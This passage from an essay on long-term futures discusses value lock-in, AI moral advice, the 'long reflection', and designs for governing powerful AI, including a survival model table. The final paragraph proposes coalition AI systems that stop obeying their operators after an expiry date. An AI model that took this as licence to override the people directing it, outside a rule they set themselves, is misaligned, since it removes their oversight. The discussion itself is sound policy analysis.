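A more basic objection is that MacAskill and Moorhouse's view can, as they accept, favour a 60% chance of a near-best future and a 40% chance of extinction over a guaranteed society that seems wonderful. Many people would take that as a reason to reject the view. Someone who does not count extra happy lives as a gain could also call common-sense utopia a success.

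Martin's report describes a similar case where a stable and fairly decent world order locks in "okay" values that nobody can improve. Martin puts question marks on both its severity and its plausibility, which seems fair given how much the assessment depends on one's moral view.

### Would wise AI correct it?

The hopeful answer is that superintelligence would be better at ethics than people. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), also by MacAskill and Moorhouse, presents this case but argues that it is not enough. AI could settle many disputes that are really about facts, point out errors in reasoning and let each person explore what they would think after millions of years of reflection. Material abundance might also help, because once people have everything they want for themselves, even a weak wish to do good could direct most of their remaining wealth.

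But people might not want this advice. Politicians usually choose advisers who share their outlook, and few ask to hear that their basic values are wrong. Some people might use a galaxy's worth of resources to build monuments to themselves. Wealth has not made people very generous so far. Billionaires give away about 6% of what their fortunes would earn at a 5% return.

Those who did reflect might reach different conclusions. MacAskill and Moorhouse suspect that any objective moral truths would seem so strange that many people would refuse to act on them. If there are no such truths, people who start with different values and reflect in different ways have little reason to end up agreeing. Past moral progress offers only limited reassurance, because it often came when mistreated groups demanded change, and some groups, such as chickens or digital workers designed to be content, could not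 do so.

These arguments make complete agreement look unlikely, but it may not be necessary. If most people want a common-sense utopia in the Milky Way, and a minority wants to fill the other galaxies with as many happy beings as possible, they could make a trade that gives each group nearly everything it wants. MacAskill and Moorhouse think this kind of trade is the most likely route to a very good future if only a narrow range of futures would be that good. Trade works less well when both sides want the same resources, and it could fail badly if some groups used threats.

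Trade also requires that people with unusual values still have something to trade. A dictator could exclude them, and so could a democratic majority that banned whatever it did not value. MacAskill once put the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at less than 1% of what it could be. After working through these arguments, he raised his estimate to 5–10%.

### Keeping the power to change course

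Ord and MacAskill have proposed a "long reflection", a stable period in which humanity is safe from catastrophe and works out what kind of future would be best before doing anything irreversible. MacAskill now prefers a broader idea. Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) describes a society that is on course for a near-best future without yet knowing what that future is. Such a society would have very little catastrophic risk, keep many options open and help better arguments win over time. Nobody could easily overturn these arrangements.

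Those aims can conflict. A society that can change its rules can correct a moral mistake, but it can also abolish a rule that was keeping everyone alive. Suppose there is a 50% chance that its values contain a serious error, and that each century of reflection has a 20% chance of correcting any error that exists. Keeping the rules open also carries a risk of catastrophe, h, in each century. If the society makes its rules permanent after T centuries, the chance that it has survived with sound values is

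(1 − h)^T × (1 − 0.5 × 0.8^T)

| Centuries of reflection | h = 10% | h = 1% | h = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 5 | 49% | 80% | 83% |
| 10 | 33% | 86% | 94% |
| 20 | 12% | 81% | 97% |
| 100 | 0.003% | 37% | 90% |

In this model, a long reflection is valuable only if the society is already fairly safe, which supports Ord's view that safety should come first. Waiting forever is also a mistake in the model, because the remaining risk eventually outweighs the benefit of further thought. The model leaves out that reflection could make values worse, and it assumes that permanent rules remove all later risk.

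The reflection may also have to happen quickly. MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that if a century of technological change had happened in a decade, the Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted little more than a day. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the American decisions, thought the Americans would probably have acted far more aggressively if they had had only 24 hours. Superintelligent advisers could speed up the thinking, but voters and governments would still need time to decide whether to trust them.

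A long reflection would also need a guardian to stop people from leaving the solar system early, though that job would be narrower than policing a galaxy. JordanStone wants a ban on interstellar travel until people know how to govern it, and cites a forecast with a median date of 2248 for the first interstellar mission. Superintelligence could bring that date much closer.

| Design | What it could prevent | How people could change it | Main weakness |
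|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent, all-powerful guardian | Almost any known danger | Only through a back door | Makes its own moral errors permanent |
| Monitors that only raise an alarm | Disasters that take time and large equipment to prepare | Each society decides how to respond | Others may respond too late |
| Coalition with an expiry date | Arms races and rival AI projects | Members negotiate new terms | Members may refuse to give up power |
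| Long reflection before settlement | Hasty, irreversible claims to space | Open debate with AI advice | Somebody must enforce the delay |

The last three designs could work together. A temporary coalition could run the monitors, forbid a short list of irreversible acts and leave everything else open to debate. The list would have to include making the coalition's own rule permanent. Delay also causes irreversible losses, since people die while they wait and distant galaxies move out of reach, but a delay of a few centuries would lose only a tiny fraction of the galaxies.

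The coalition's expiry date is the hardest part to enforce, because its members would control the world's most powerful AI when they were due to step down. One answer is to build the coalition's AI systems to stop obeying it on the agreed date unless the members have renewed its mandate by the agreed procedure, just as an army under Shulman's treaty would refuse an illegal attack. Outsiders would need to inspect those systems before the coalition became too strong for anyone to insist on an inspection.
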